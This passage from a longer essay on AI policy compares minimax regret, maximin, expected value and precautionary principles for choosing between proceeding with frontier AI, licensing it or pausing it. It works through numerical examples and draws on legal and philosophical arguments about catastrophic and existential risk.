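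Losses that no option can prevent do not affect regret. Suppose the regulator adds a third state in which catastrophe comes whatever it does. The outcomes are −1,000 for proceeding, −1,001 for licensing and −1,002 for a pause, because people enjoy more of AI's benefits before the catastrophe when there are fewer limits. Maximin would now select proceeding without new limits because its worst outcome is one point better than licensing's. The largest regrets would still be 990 for proceeding, 50 for licensing and 100 for a pause. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider this an advantage of minimax regret for planners, since it makes little sense to give up large gains elsewhere for a tiny improvement in one disastrous scenario. They also ran a small simulation with two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between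 0 and 1. The average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret (0.329) than under the cost version of maximin (0.343).

### When the only alternative is a pause

Licensing may not be available, for instance because the regulator has no staff able to judge the models. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, analyzes a choice of the same form, in which a planner knows the value of the existing policy but can only place the value of a new one between two bounds. Here, let a pause be worth a known amount *A*, and let proceeding be worth something between *L* and *H*, where *L* < *A* < *H*.

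- If the regulator proceeds, the largest regret arises when proceeding turns out to be worth *L*. It equals *A* − *L*.
- If the regulator pauses, the largest regret arises when proceeding would have been worth *H*. It equals *H* − *A*.

Under this rule, the regulator therefore proceeds only if *A* − *L* is smaller than *H* − *A*, or equivalently if the midpoint (*L* + *H*)/2 is greater than *A*. If *A* is 0, *L* is −1,000 and *H* is +100, the midpoint is −450, so the regulator pauses. The regulator would proceed only if the possible gain were larger than the possible loss of 1,000. Maximin would require a pause even then, because the lower bound on proceeding would still be below zero.

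Manski points out that a planner whose best guess for the new policy is the midpoint of its bounds makes the same choice as one who uses minimax regret. If *L* and *H* are the only two outcomes, that best guess gives each a probability of one half. This is awkward for anyone who adopted the rule to avoid naming a probability. With these numbers, proceeding has a higher expected value than a pause whenever the chance of danger is below about 9 percent, and both the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians from 2022 are well below that. A planner who uses minimax regret pauses anyway, as would someone who put the chance of danger at 50 percent.

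A defender can fairly answer that the implied 50 percent is a by-product of the arithmetic and nobody has to believe it, but the regulator still needs to explain why people who trust a much lower figure should accept the result. With more options and states, minimax regret can select an option that no set of probabilities would make best, as Anderson and Zachary show in a case with three options and three scenarios. Licensing in the standing example does not have this problem, because it has the highest expected value for any chance of danger between about 2.1 and 61.5 percent.

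The rule's advantage is that it weighs two kinds of mistake by how much harm each would do. Manski contrasts this with the statistical tests used to decide whether a new treatment replaces an old one. By convention, those tests allow a 5 percent chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10 to 20 percent chance of rejecting one that is better, however much harm either mistake would do. People who say that AI companies should be free to proceed until there is proof of danger use a similar convention, with "AI is safe" as the assumption to be disproved. Minimax regret has no such default, and it favors a pause here only because the loss from wrongly proceeding is ten times the loss from wrongly pausing.

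### Diversification and its limits

A health service choosing between two treatments does not have to give every patient the same one. Manski shows that if a planner can divide a population between two options, minimax regret recommends a mixture, while maximin still gives everyone the option with the better worst case. With a known option worth *A*, the share that should receive the uncertain option is:

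(*H* − *A*)/(*H* − *L*)

In the example this is 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. If the uncertain option proves safe, the 91 percent who did not receive it miss a gain, so the regret is about 91. If it proves dangerous, the 9 percent who received it suffer the loss, and the regret is again about 91. No other split has a lower maximum regret. Pausing for everyone has a maximum regret of 100, and proceeding for everyone has a maximum of 1,000.

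The 9 percent is also the chance of danger at which proceeding and pausing have equal expected value, because both figures come from the same equation. A planner who splits the population this way hedges against both mistakes, which Manski describes as avoiding "putting all eggs in one basket."

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment often forbid such a split. The planner must then give everyone the uncertain option if its ideal share is above one half, and the other option if it is below. Here the ideal share is 9 percent, so the planner would choose a pause.

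Frontier AI raises a more serious difficulty than the one about equal treatment. Research on treatments usually assumes, as Dominitz and Manski explain, that what one person receives does not affect anyone else's outcome. This is reasonable for a blood-pressure drug but not for an AI system that could escape human control or help someone release a pathogen, because people who had never used the system would suffer too. Suppose a regulator allows deployment to 9 percent of the population, and dangerous AI costs the full 1,000 wherever it is first deployed. The regret if AI is dangerous is then 1,000 instead of 91, and a complete pause is again the better choice. A smaller share would not help, since any deployment exposes everyone. Drawing lots, with a 9 percent chance of proceeding everywhere, would not help either, because the regret would average 91 only over many draws and the regulator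 has only one world to draw for.

Diversification still works for AI harms that stay where they occur. A health ministry unsure about an AI diagnostic tool could introduce it in some hospitals and not others, and a mistake would hurt only the patients in those hospitals.

Licensing and pacing works differently from diversification, although both lie between proceeding and pausing. Giving 80 percent of the population access to AI would bring +80 if AI were safe and −800 if it were dangerous, even if only users were harmed. Licensing is worth −60 in the dangerous state because it is supposed to stop dangerous models or limit what they can do. If it only reduced the number of people using them, it would offer little protection against a catastrophe that spreads.

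### Dependence on the menu

The main theoretical objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the others wins. Suppose someone proposes a costly defense program of sealed shelters, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure. It would be worth −200 if AI proved safe, because the money would be wasted, and +100 if AI proved dangerous, because the world would be better protected than it is today. The best outcome in the dangerous state is now +100 instead of −10, so every other option's regret in that state rises by 110.

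| Option | Regret if AI proves safe | Regret if AI proves dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed without new limits | 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| License and pace | 20 | 160 | 160 |
| Pause | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Defense program | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Adding the defense program to the menu changes the minimax regret choice from licensing to the pause, even though the program itself is not chosen. Licensing is still 80 points better than a pause if AI is safe and 50 points worse if it is dangerous. Expected value would favor the pause on this longer menu only if the chance of danger were between about 61.5 and 64.5 percent, with licensing better below that range and the defense program better above it.

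Decision theorists say that such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice among the existing ones. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimizes regret is indifferent between three of four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, the player strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. It also notes that this never happens with maximin-type rules. In the running example, maximin still selects the pause when the defense program is available, because the program's worst outcome is −200.

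Menu dependence lets people manipulate the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is best in some scenario, adding an artificial option with suitable numbers can make the original option the minimax regret choice. Opponents of regulation could use this as easily as supporters of a pause. For example, opponents might propose an all-out national race to build AI, worth +1,100 if AI is safe and −2,000 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets would then be 1,000 for proceeding, 1,020 for licensing, 1,100 for a pause and 1,990 for the race, so the regulator would reject the race and proceed without new limits.

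The danger also matters in practice. The operator of Britain's electricity grid uses minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which parts of the network to reinforce. Anderson and Zachary warn that the method is open to gaming when several firms submit projects.

They also show that a regulator's choice can depend on whether it considers measures together or one at a time. In an AI version of their example, each of two identical safeguards causes a loss of 3 if AI is safe, while leaving it out causes a loss of 4 if AI is dangerous. An agency that considers each safeguard separately adopts both, since 3 is less than 4. If it considers them together, the largest regret is 8 with neither, 6 with both and 4 with only one, so it adopts one. Maximin gives the same odd result here. But minimax regret has a further weakness when there are three or more scenarios, because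 pairwise comparisons can form a cycle in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first.

### Stoye's axioms and the case for regret

Anderson and Zachary prove that any continuous regret-based rule that also satisfies independence must be equivalent to maximizing expected value under some set of probabilities. So anyone who wants to judge options by regret without using probabilities has to accept some dependence on the menu.

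The economist Jörg Stoye listed eight axioms, or basic requirements on choices, and proved that only minimax regret satisfies all of them. One of them, symmetry, which maximin also satisfies, rules out treating some states as more likely than others. Two others are weaker versions of independence. Under the first, when no option's outcome depends on the state, adding a new option cannot change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. The second applies the same rule to a new option that never beats the best existing option in any state. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which extends Stoye's result, calls this second axiom "Independence of Never Strictly Optimal Alternatives".

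The second axiom protects against one kind of manipulation. Advertisers sometimes add an inferior product to a range to make a similar, better one look more attractive, and *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is never open to this "decoy effect". For example, adding a clumsier licensing scheme worth +70 and −90 does not change the choice between licensing and a pause. To manipulate the result, someone has to add an option that would be the best available in at least one state, as the defense program and the national race both are. A regulator can guard against this by checking such proposals and rejecting any that could not be carried out or whose promised benefits are unsupported.

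When the new option is genuine, supporters of the rule reply that the choice ought to change, because regret depends on what was possible. As Anderson and Zachary describe it, people care about what they might have had as well as what they got, and learning that another choice would have been better is a loss in itself. If a working defense program was available and AI proved dangerous, an inquiry would ask why the government had not built it, and −60 would look like a worse failure than it did without that option.

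The reply explains why an official might fear that inquiry more once the shelter program is an option, but it is less convincing as a guide to what is good for the public. People living under licensing in the dangerous state are just as badly off whether or not the program was an option. If the program makes licensing look inadequate, the natural response is to build it or to combine part of it with licensing. It would be strange to move to a pause instead, since a pause doesn't provide shelters either.

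Anderson and Zachary discuss a compromise that measures each option against the median outcome in a state instead of the best. Extreme options have less influence on a median, and the proof that an artificial option can change the result no longer holds. In the running example, this version selects licensing from the original three options, and it still does after either the defense program or the national race is added.

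### Extinction, vast futures and single states

Minimax regret depends less on disastrous outcomes than maximin does, but one extreme state can still determine the choice. Making the catastrophe under proceeding a thousand times worse, at −1,000,000, does not change the choice by itself, because licensing avoids that outcome. But if the list includes a state in which licensing fails and ends in the same catastrophe, while the payoff from a pause stays at −10, the largest regret for licensing becomes 999,990. No ordinary benefit from medicine or income could then move the regulator away from a pause, even if licensing works in a thousand other states.

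Enormous values can also favor development. Some people think that safe AI would open up a vast future and that a pause might become permanent. If that future is worth 1,000,000, a pause has a regret of 1,000,000 in the safe state. With the catastrophe back at −1,000, the largest regret for proceeding is still only 990. If licensing gave up a fifth of the vast future, its regret would be 200,000 and the rule would favor proceeding. If the catastrophe is instead valued at −1,000,000 and licensing is not an option, the largest regret is 999,990 for proceeding and 1,000,000 for a pause. The choice then depends on a ten-point difference between two guesses that could each be wrong by hundreds of thousands.

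Minimax regret does not work with infinite values. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) states that the values on a menu must have an upper bound for regret to be finite. If one option could bring an infinitely good outcome, every option that fell infinitely short of it would have infinite regret, and the regulator could not rank those options. The same is true of options that allow an infinitely bad outcome that another option would avoid.

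*Dark Speculation* (2025) considers what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates the likelihood or severity of an AI catastrophe. Minimax regret does not use probabilities, so overestimating the likelihood matters only if it adds a state that does not belong on the list of possible states. Overestimating the severity, however, changes the regrets directly. Dominitz and Manski say that a realistic list of states should avoid both unjustified certainty and the "nihilist" habit of ignoring credible information, but they admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of "realistic".

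Considering more scenarios does not necessarily mean that more of them influence the choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner sets one or more continuous quantities, and certain conditions on the costs hold, the number of scenarios that determine the choice is at most one more than the number of quantities. A regulator choosing a single number, such as a cap on computing power, could therefore study fifty scenarios and find that only two determined the answer, in which case the argument over the cap would be about those two.

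Climate research has applied minimax regret on a realistic scale. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each version, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 versions, an approach called robust decision making. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy chosen by treating every version as equally likely took nearly thirty years longer.

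The difference arose because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much produced four times the average regret of emitting that much too little, and fifteen times the maximum regret. The high regrets came mostly from states in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect economists disagree about. Rennels and colleagues checked their result by ranking the policies on average regret instead of maximum regret. The best policy was nearly the same until 2050, so the case for fast cuts did not rest on the single worst state. A regulator who used minimax regret for AI could run the same check. If licensing had the lowest average regret and a pause had the lowest maximum regret, the case for the pause would depend on an extreme state, and people could argue about whether that state was credible.

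### Published uses in AI policy

Economists have used minimax regret to study many kinds of regulation. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) lists work on regulating monopolies and on rules for approving innovations, a problem close to licensing AI. Few published papers apply the rule to AI policy, and few people, if any, seem to have used it to choose between proceeding, licensing and pausing.

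Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to the narrower question of how a regulator should divide an AI company's computing power among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and services for customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75 percent in the main scenario, which Gan based on other people's judgments of the risk and does not present as a forecast. The regulator has to fix the shares before knowing which of 13 possible accounts of how safety research works is correct. These differ, for instance, in how productive the research is and whether its results still apply to stronger models. The regulator must also keep within a limit on lost customer services and may not delay any step in capability by more than 12 months.

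Regret here is how many percentage points higher the chance of catastrophe is than the lowest a regulator who knew the truth could have achieved. Gan searched 11,804 possible divisions of computing power. If customers can immediately use the computing power freed when capability research ends, the minimax regret rule keeps capability research at 50 percent and raises safety research to 14.5 percent by reducing the customers' share. Its largest regret is 5.9 points. If customers cannot use the freed computing power, the rule cuts capability research to 41 percent and its largest regret is 4.9 points.

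Nearly all of the regret comes from the possibility that safety research also speeds up capability research. In the ten cases where it does not, not knowing which case is true adds at most 0.28 points of regret. In the version where customers can use the extra computing power, finding out whether safety research has this effect would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. A regulator could use such results to decide what to investigate first.

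A choice with little regret can still be very dangerous. In one of Gan's cases, where the danger continues after AI reaches its final level, the chosen division has no regret but a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe, because no permitted option does better and all of them are bad. The 12-month limit excludes a longer pause, and adding one as an option could change every regret in the calculation.

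The results also depend on how the harm is measured. With the chosen division, the chance of catastrophe falls by about 17 points in Gan's baseline case, from 75 to about 58 percent, but by less than 1 point in the case where danger continues, from 99.98 to 99.25 percent. If the regulator instead adds up the monthly hazard (the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet), the total falls by roughly 40 percent in both cases. Gan notes that measuring regret in hazard instead of probability could change the ranking when catastrophe is close to certain, and that neither measure avoids this problem.

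## Precautionary principles triggered by the threat of catastrophe

Precautionary principles apply only when an activity threatens serious harm, and they call for protective measures even without proof that the harm will happen. Maximin and minimax regret, by contrast, can rank the options in any decision, however small the stakes. Governments began writing precautionary principles into environmental treaties in the 1980s, partly because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, officials had often ignored early warnings and allowed damage that timely action could have prevented. The same principles now appear in arguments for restricting AI, but the name covers claims of very different strength.

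### Three claims that share a name

The mildest precautionary claim is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars states that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but does not specify what anyone should do. A regulator could still refuse to restrict AI because the restrictions cost too much. The European Environment Agency criticizes common definitions of the principle for using triple negatives and for not mentioning how strong the evidence must be in each case.

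A more demanding claim is that developers must prove their products safe. The UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) took this approach, stating that activities "should not proceed" if nobody fully understands their possible harms. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) extend it to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harms, including any threat to human existence. They draw on a dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who reasoned that the party creating a danger may have most of the information about it.

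There is good reason to make companies test their models and disclose the results, but proof of safety is a much stronger requirement. Tests can reveal dangerous behavior but cannot show that none remains, so requiring proof would at present amount to an indefinite pause on releases. Sunstein also objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because each carries some risk. Supporters of a pause could not prove that a pause is safe either. A burden-of-proof rule therefore settles little until someone decides which option is the default.

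Catastrophic precaution is the rule of taking strong protective measures once a catastrophe is plausible enough, without waiting for proof. Unlike the Rio Declaration's wording, it requires action. But minor or far-fetched harms do not trigger it, so most new products could go on sale without proof of safety.

### Sunstein's catastrophic and irreversible harm principles

Sunstein rejects precaution as a general rule but has defended two narrower principles since the mid-2000s. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators take special precautions against the worst scenarios when a catastrophe is possible. Sunstein gives three reasons for it:

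- People often fail to see how large an expected loss a small chance of an enormous disaster represents.
- Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and pay off in the distant future.
- Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities.

Only the last reason departs from expected-value reasoning. The other two suggest that officials will do too little even when they know the odds. Sunstein adds that regulators should choose the least expensive means of reaching their goal. Druzin and colleagues quote his view that, within that limit, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" if nobody can assign probabilities to a catastrophe.

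The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle covers losses that nobody could undo. Under this principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely such a loss is should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Sunstein compares this to buying a financial option, where an investor pays a fee for the right to buy or sell at a set price in the future, and so gains from being able to wait and see. A temporary pause on frontier AI would work the same way, and the benefits lost during the pause would correspond to the fee.

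The standing example shows when the fee is worth paying. Suppose a one-year pause costs 5 points whether or not AI is dangerous, and has a chance *q* of revealing the truth. If the truth comes out, the regulator proceeds with safe AI and extends the pause on dangerous AI. If it does not, the regulator proceeds anyway. With *p* again standing for the chance of danger, the expected gain over proceeding at once is:

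990*pq* − 5

The option is worth taking when *p* times *q* is above about 0.5 percent. At a 3 percent chance of danger, the pause needs about a 17 percent chance of revealing the truth, which falls to about 5 percent at a 10 percent chance of danger. If the regulator can also license, and would do so whenever the truth stayed hidden, the 17 percent rises to about 24 percent. A pause during which nobody learns anything has no option value, however great the danger, so this argument supports a pause only together with research that could settle the question.

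Sunstein points out that precautions can be irreversible too, because regulators may be unable to recover what they spend on them. A regulator would also have to ask whether a pause could be undone.

### What a usable principle has to specify

To apply catastrophic precaution, a regulator has to settle four things. The settings in the table are arbitrary and only illustrate how the rule works in the standing example.

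| Part | What it settles | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | How bad the outcome must be | Worse than −500 |
| Plausibility threshold | How likely or well supported the outcome must be | At least a 1 percent chance if nobody restrains AI |
| Remedy | What the regulator must then do | Reject every option that could lead to the outcome |
| Test of proportion | How much the remedy may cost | Of the remaining options, choose the one that gives up least if AI is safe |

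With these settings, a 3 percent chance of danger triggers the rule. The regulator must reject proceeding, which could end at −1,000, and chooses licensing over a pause because licensing gives up 20 points instead of 100 if AI is safe. At 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' median from 2022, the rule does not apply and the regulator needs another way to decide. If the harm threshold were −50, licensing would also fail because its worst outcome is −60, leaving only the pause.

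The rule therefore avoids maximin's tendency to give up large benefits for a slightly better worst case. But its requirements change abruptly at the thresholds. It requires no action when the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 percent but strong measures when the chance is 1.1 percent, and it requires the same measures at 60 percent as at 1.1 percent.

A plausibility threshold can be qualitative rather than a percentage. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea required precaution wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled in a 2001 dispute over asbestos that a government may rely on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. Under standards like these, regulators ask who holds a view and on what evidence. The threat of extinction from AI would easily meet them,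 since a Nobel laureate and several leading developers take it seriously. Many other threats would too, so these standards exclude much less than a numerical threshold could.

In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) objects that a threshold for ignoring remote dangers is arbitrary, and that people have proposed many without agreeing on one. Munthe also objects that the philosopher Daniel Steel's test of proportion, which requires regulators to achieve a given level of precaution at the lowest cost, leaves open what that level should be. In the standing example, the cost test favors licensing over a pause only because someone has already decided that a loss of 60 is acceptable.

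### The argument for a pause

A supporter of a pause can fill in the four parts to produce an argument with six premises:

1. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of control to AI, is bad enough to call for strong measures.
2. Continued work on frontier AI makes such an outcome plausible.
3. Proof of the danger may come too late to act on.
4. A pause would greatly reduce the danger.
5. No milder measure would reduce it enough.
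6. The benefits lost are an acceptable price.

If all six are true, governments should impose a pause.

Nobody seriously disputes that extinction is bad enough to meet a precautionary principle's harm threshold, but people disagree about what else does. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, wants to include a future in which people survive but competition with AI for resources leaves them with miserable lives. Vredenburgh was responding to an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might survive AI. In their reply, they accept that they left this outcome out but question how likely it is. They ask why AI systems would stop at subsistence if competition had led them to push people down that far. Including more outcomes makes the threshold easier to meet, but the plausible danger may then no longer be the one that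 justifies a pause.

The claim that extinction is plausible draws the most hostility. When California considered a bill on frontier models in 2024, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress said the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Druzin and colleagues answer that so many leading experts are alarmed that the threat meets the legal standard of serious or irreversible damage. Expert alarm is good evidence that the danger is more than fiction, but much weaker evidence that its probability exceeds any particular percentage, because the experts' own estimates differ so widely.

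Supporters of early action on climate change faced the same demand for proof. In 1991, when the science was less settled, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert van Lierop told other negotiators, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The legal scholar John McGinnis, by contrast, considers the threat from AI remote and advises governments to postpone regulation aimed at it until they know more.

Whether waiting is safe depends on how much warning people would get. Vredenburgh uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which arrive as one abrupt event, and accumulative risks, which gradually weaken society until some shock brings it down. Financial crises are accumulative. Banks held less and less cash over decades of deregulation, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so early failures did not lead to stricter rules. If AI spread through armies, markets and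 governments in a similar way, small accidents might give no useful warning. Vredenburgh suggests testing how resilient these systems are, as central banks now do with stress tests. That would be better than simply waiting, but it is a milder measure than a pause.

Someone who accepts that the danger is plausible and urgent can still doubt that a pause would reduce it. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a ban in Europe alone would probably have little effect on the total harm, because the United States and China would carry on. The claim that a pause would reduce the danger is much easier to defend if the pause covers all the leading developers.

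The argument's most vulnerable claim is that nothing milder than a pause would work. This is false in the running example, where licensing cuts the worst loss from 1,000 to 60, but it would be true if a licensing office would eventually approve a disastrous model. Someone who accepts the first three premises but trusts licensing has good reason to support strong regulation but no reason yet to support a pause.

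The last premise concerns what people would give up by taking precautions. McGinnis argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, while there is no consensus that it threatens human existence. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warn that precaution would slow economic growth and social progress. Even a benefit that is certain can be too small to justify a risk of extinction, so McGinnis's argument does not refute the premise. But to defend it, supporters of a pause have to compare what people would lose with what they would gain, and precautionary principles appeal to many people because they seem to avoid that comparison.

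### Many small steps

Even a regulator who accepts every premise has to decide whether to apply the principle to the next model or to every model that developers will build over the coming decades. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) raises this problem for precautionary principles in general in *Time for caution*. One of their main attractions is that they seem to stop people from putting off action on dangers that are hard to measure. Thoma argues that they may fail at this, because risks serious enough to trigger them typically build up over time.

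Vredenburgh applies the argument to AI. Suppose developers plan 50 models, each slightly more advanced than the last, and each brings a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that the regulator's plausibility threshold is 5 percent. No single model comes close to it. But the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the series is:

1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 22 percent

Adding the 50 risks gives 25 percent, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe that ends the series can happen only once. A regulator will approve all 50 models if it examines them one at a time, but will want to stop the series if it examines them together.

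Nothing in the principle determines which of these views is correct. Vredenburgh thinks it would probably even require developers to go ahead with each model considered alone, because the risk is so small and the benefits to medicine, public services and economic growth are significant. The regulator can't look for a policy that is right on both views, because they conflict. Knowing that the total risk is close to the threshold may not help either, because such thresholds are likely to be vague, and no single additional model ever seems to push the total over.

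Expected value largely avoids the problem because it includes every risk, however small. If each of the 50 models brings 2 of the 100 points that safe AI is worth, and a catastrophe would lose 1,000, then each model has an expected loss of 5 and an expected benefit of about 2. A regulator who uses expected value therefore rejects both the individual models and the series. Catastrophic precaution treats any chance below the threshold as zero, so the 50 risks still add up to zero.

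Cappelen and colleagues accept much of this as a point about politics, since no single year of AI development would obviously cause alarm. But they argue that the principle, properly applied, would require a ban at some point. Part of their reply relies on sophisticated choice, decision theorists' term for taking into account how today's decision will affect later ones. Each year of development builds AI more deeply into society and makes further development more likely, so the regulator should count some of the later danger against today's model.

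This can make a large difference. Suppose that approving the first model raises the chance that the other 49 will be approved from 20 to 60 percent. Those 49 models carry a combined risk of about 22 percent. Approving the first one then raises the total chance of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points instead of 0.5, well above the 5 percent threshold. The result depends on an estimate of political momentum, which is at least as hard to measure as the danger. But a regulator who ignored momentum would be assuming that it is zero.

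They also argue that risk that keeps growing must eventually cross the threshold, even if nobody can say exactly when. If the regulator keeps a running total in the 50-model example, the cumulative risk is about 4.9 percent after ten models and 5.4 percent after eleven, so the regulator would refuse the eleventh. A running total works well for accumulative risks, where each new system leaves society a little more fragile and the danger remains.

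The growing-risk reply works less well if each model is a separate gamble. Once the world has survived ten models, the risk they posed is over, and the eleventh still carries only 0.5 percent. The total risk from the remaining models also falls as the series goes on, from 22 percent with 50 to go to 4.9 percent with ten to go. A regulator who considered only the remaining models would therefore forbid developers to start the series but let them finish it. The reply needs either danger that persists or later models that are more dangerous than earlier ones. Many people who worry about AI expect both.

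Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the whole series, because they have been so short-sighted about climate change. An accident might then be more likely than careful reasoning to bring about a ban. But a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a mere means to help others. Cappelen and colleagues say they propose to use accidents to win support for a ban, but do not support causing them.

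### How much precaution is enough

A regulator who does look at the whole series and finds the danger serious still has to decide when to stop taking precautions. Munthe uses the term "price of precaution" for all the downsides of caution, including the money spent on studying a danger, any new risks the studies create, and the benefits lost by waiting. For most dangers, institutions set a limit on this price. For example, a drug regulator asks for certain kinds of evidence and then decides, even though it could always learn more from further trials. The limit is reasonable because at some point reaching a decision matters more than being more certain.

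Munthe argues that existential risks remove this limit, since it is hard to see what could matter more than making sure about the end of humanity. Each such risk becomes a "black hole" that could absorb all of people's time and money. Choosing the cheapest precautions would reduce waste but not limit the total spent.

The reasoning reminds Munthe of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practice religion because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs the cost. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about existential risks, rejected the comparison on three grounds:

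- Religions make incompatible demands, so the wager does not support any particular action. Munthe answers that people can imagine just as many incompatible routes to extinction.
- Religious doctrines have much weaker evidence behind them. Munthe answers that the case for acting on existential risks rests on the size of the harm and was supposed to hold even when the evidence is uncertain.
- People who worry about existential risks ask for only moderate effort. Munthe answers that they have not explained why moderate effort is enough.

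Munthe is right that moderation needs a justification. The answer about evidence is less convincing for AI than for damnation, because researchers can learn something about how later AI systems might behave by testing existing ones, while nobody can run such tests for damnation.

A pause would use up only part of what people have. In the standing example, its only loss is 100 points if AI is safe. But research will never reduce the chance of catastrophe to zero, so a regulator who asks for more certainty whenever extinction remains possible will never lift the pause.

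Munthe suggests two ways out, the first of which is to identify an option that is good enough. A new technology might present ten options, from using it immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of study in between. If the sixth is good enough, the first five are irresponsible and the last four become much harder to justify. The standard has to be absolute, because the threat of extinction would distort any standard that depended on the stakes. Munthe thinks, for instance, that people should not give up on clean drinking water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to pay for interstellar migration as insurance against meteorites. But Munthe admits that no one has yet worked out what makes an option good enough. In the running example, people who accept a loss of 60 would call licensing good enough, while others would choose the pause.

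Munthe slightly prefers a more practical solution. Governments should decide in advance when precautions will end and what would justify ending them early, even if the exact limits are somewhat arbitrary, because people are reluctant to begin open-ended projects and equally reluctant to abandon projects they have begun. A pause could have a fixed length or published conditions for lifting it. However, a fixed date might arrive before researchers have solved the problem, and strict conditions might never be met, which would create the open-ended commitment that Munthe wants to avoid.

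### Precaution as a duty under international law

Whether or not philosophers can justify precaution against catastrophe, Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI as such a precaution. The Rio Declaration and many environmental treaties include the precautionary principle, and governments and courts have since applied it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is now a general principle of international law and that it also covers a threat to human existence.

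The right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects, turns that principle into a duty. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, holds that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if no one has died. In a 2022 case against Australia, the committee considered dangers from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The duty can also cover threats that people did not cause, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to a natural disaster. Human rights law binds states and not companies, so a state would meet the duty by regulating the developers within its territory. Druzin and colleagues add that a state can be responsible for harm that these developers' activities cause abroad.

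Druzin and colleagues give cost a limited role. They take the Rio Declaration's reference to "cost-effective" measures to mean the cheapest way of reaching a given level of protection. A cost–benefit analysis would also assess whether that level is worth its cost. They cite the European Commission, which said in 2000 that judging whether a measure is proportionate cannot be reduced to an economic cost–benefit analysis, and a European Union court that gave public health precedence over economic interests. On this view, McGinnis cannot defeat the duty by showing that AI's economic benefits exceed its expected harms. But the law then has the gap that Munthe found in Steel's test, because a rule about the cheapest way to reach a level of protection does not set that level.

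The right to life also covers people whom AI could save. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to protect life, such as during disease outbreaks. A government could argue that a long pause threatens that right too, and a court would then have to weigh the lives a pause might protect against those AI might save.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge several authorities that count against their view of the law. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general or customary principle. In its 2011 opinion, the law of the sea chamber described only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that precaution in general international law applies only to the environment. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on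 the Uruguay River, the International Court of Justice refused to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. That ruling weakens the proposal to make AI developers prove their products safe, which Druzin and colleagues admit does not yet have enough international support.

The claim that precaution requires states to regulate, rather than only permitting them to, is also open to dispute. The jurist James Crawford described a weaker reading, in which precaution justifies a state's choice to regulate but does not oblige it to. That reading would still help a government defend AI restrictions against a trade complaint. In human rights law, the committee's explicit support for precaution concerns the environment and climate change. When the police fail to protect a particular person, the European Court has used a stricter test, asking whether the authorities knew, or should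 have known, of "a real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues reply that requiring such a risk in every case would make human rights law less useful against grave but uncertain dangers. Their argument gives courts a strong reason to extend the law, but it does not show that courts have already done so.

Even if courts accepted the duty, it would not clearly favor a pause. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open, and courts give states some freedom in how they protect life. The European Court's list of what states must regulate in dangerous activities includes licensing and supervision. A government with a working licensing system could argue that it already complies, and anyone seeking a court-ordered pause would have to show that licensing does not protect people's lives.

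## Rules that use ranges of probability

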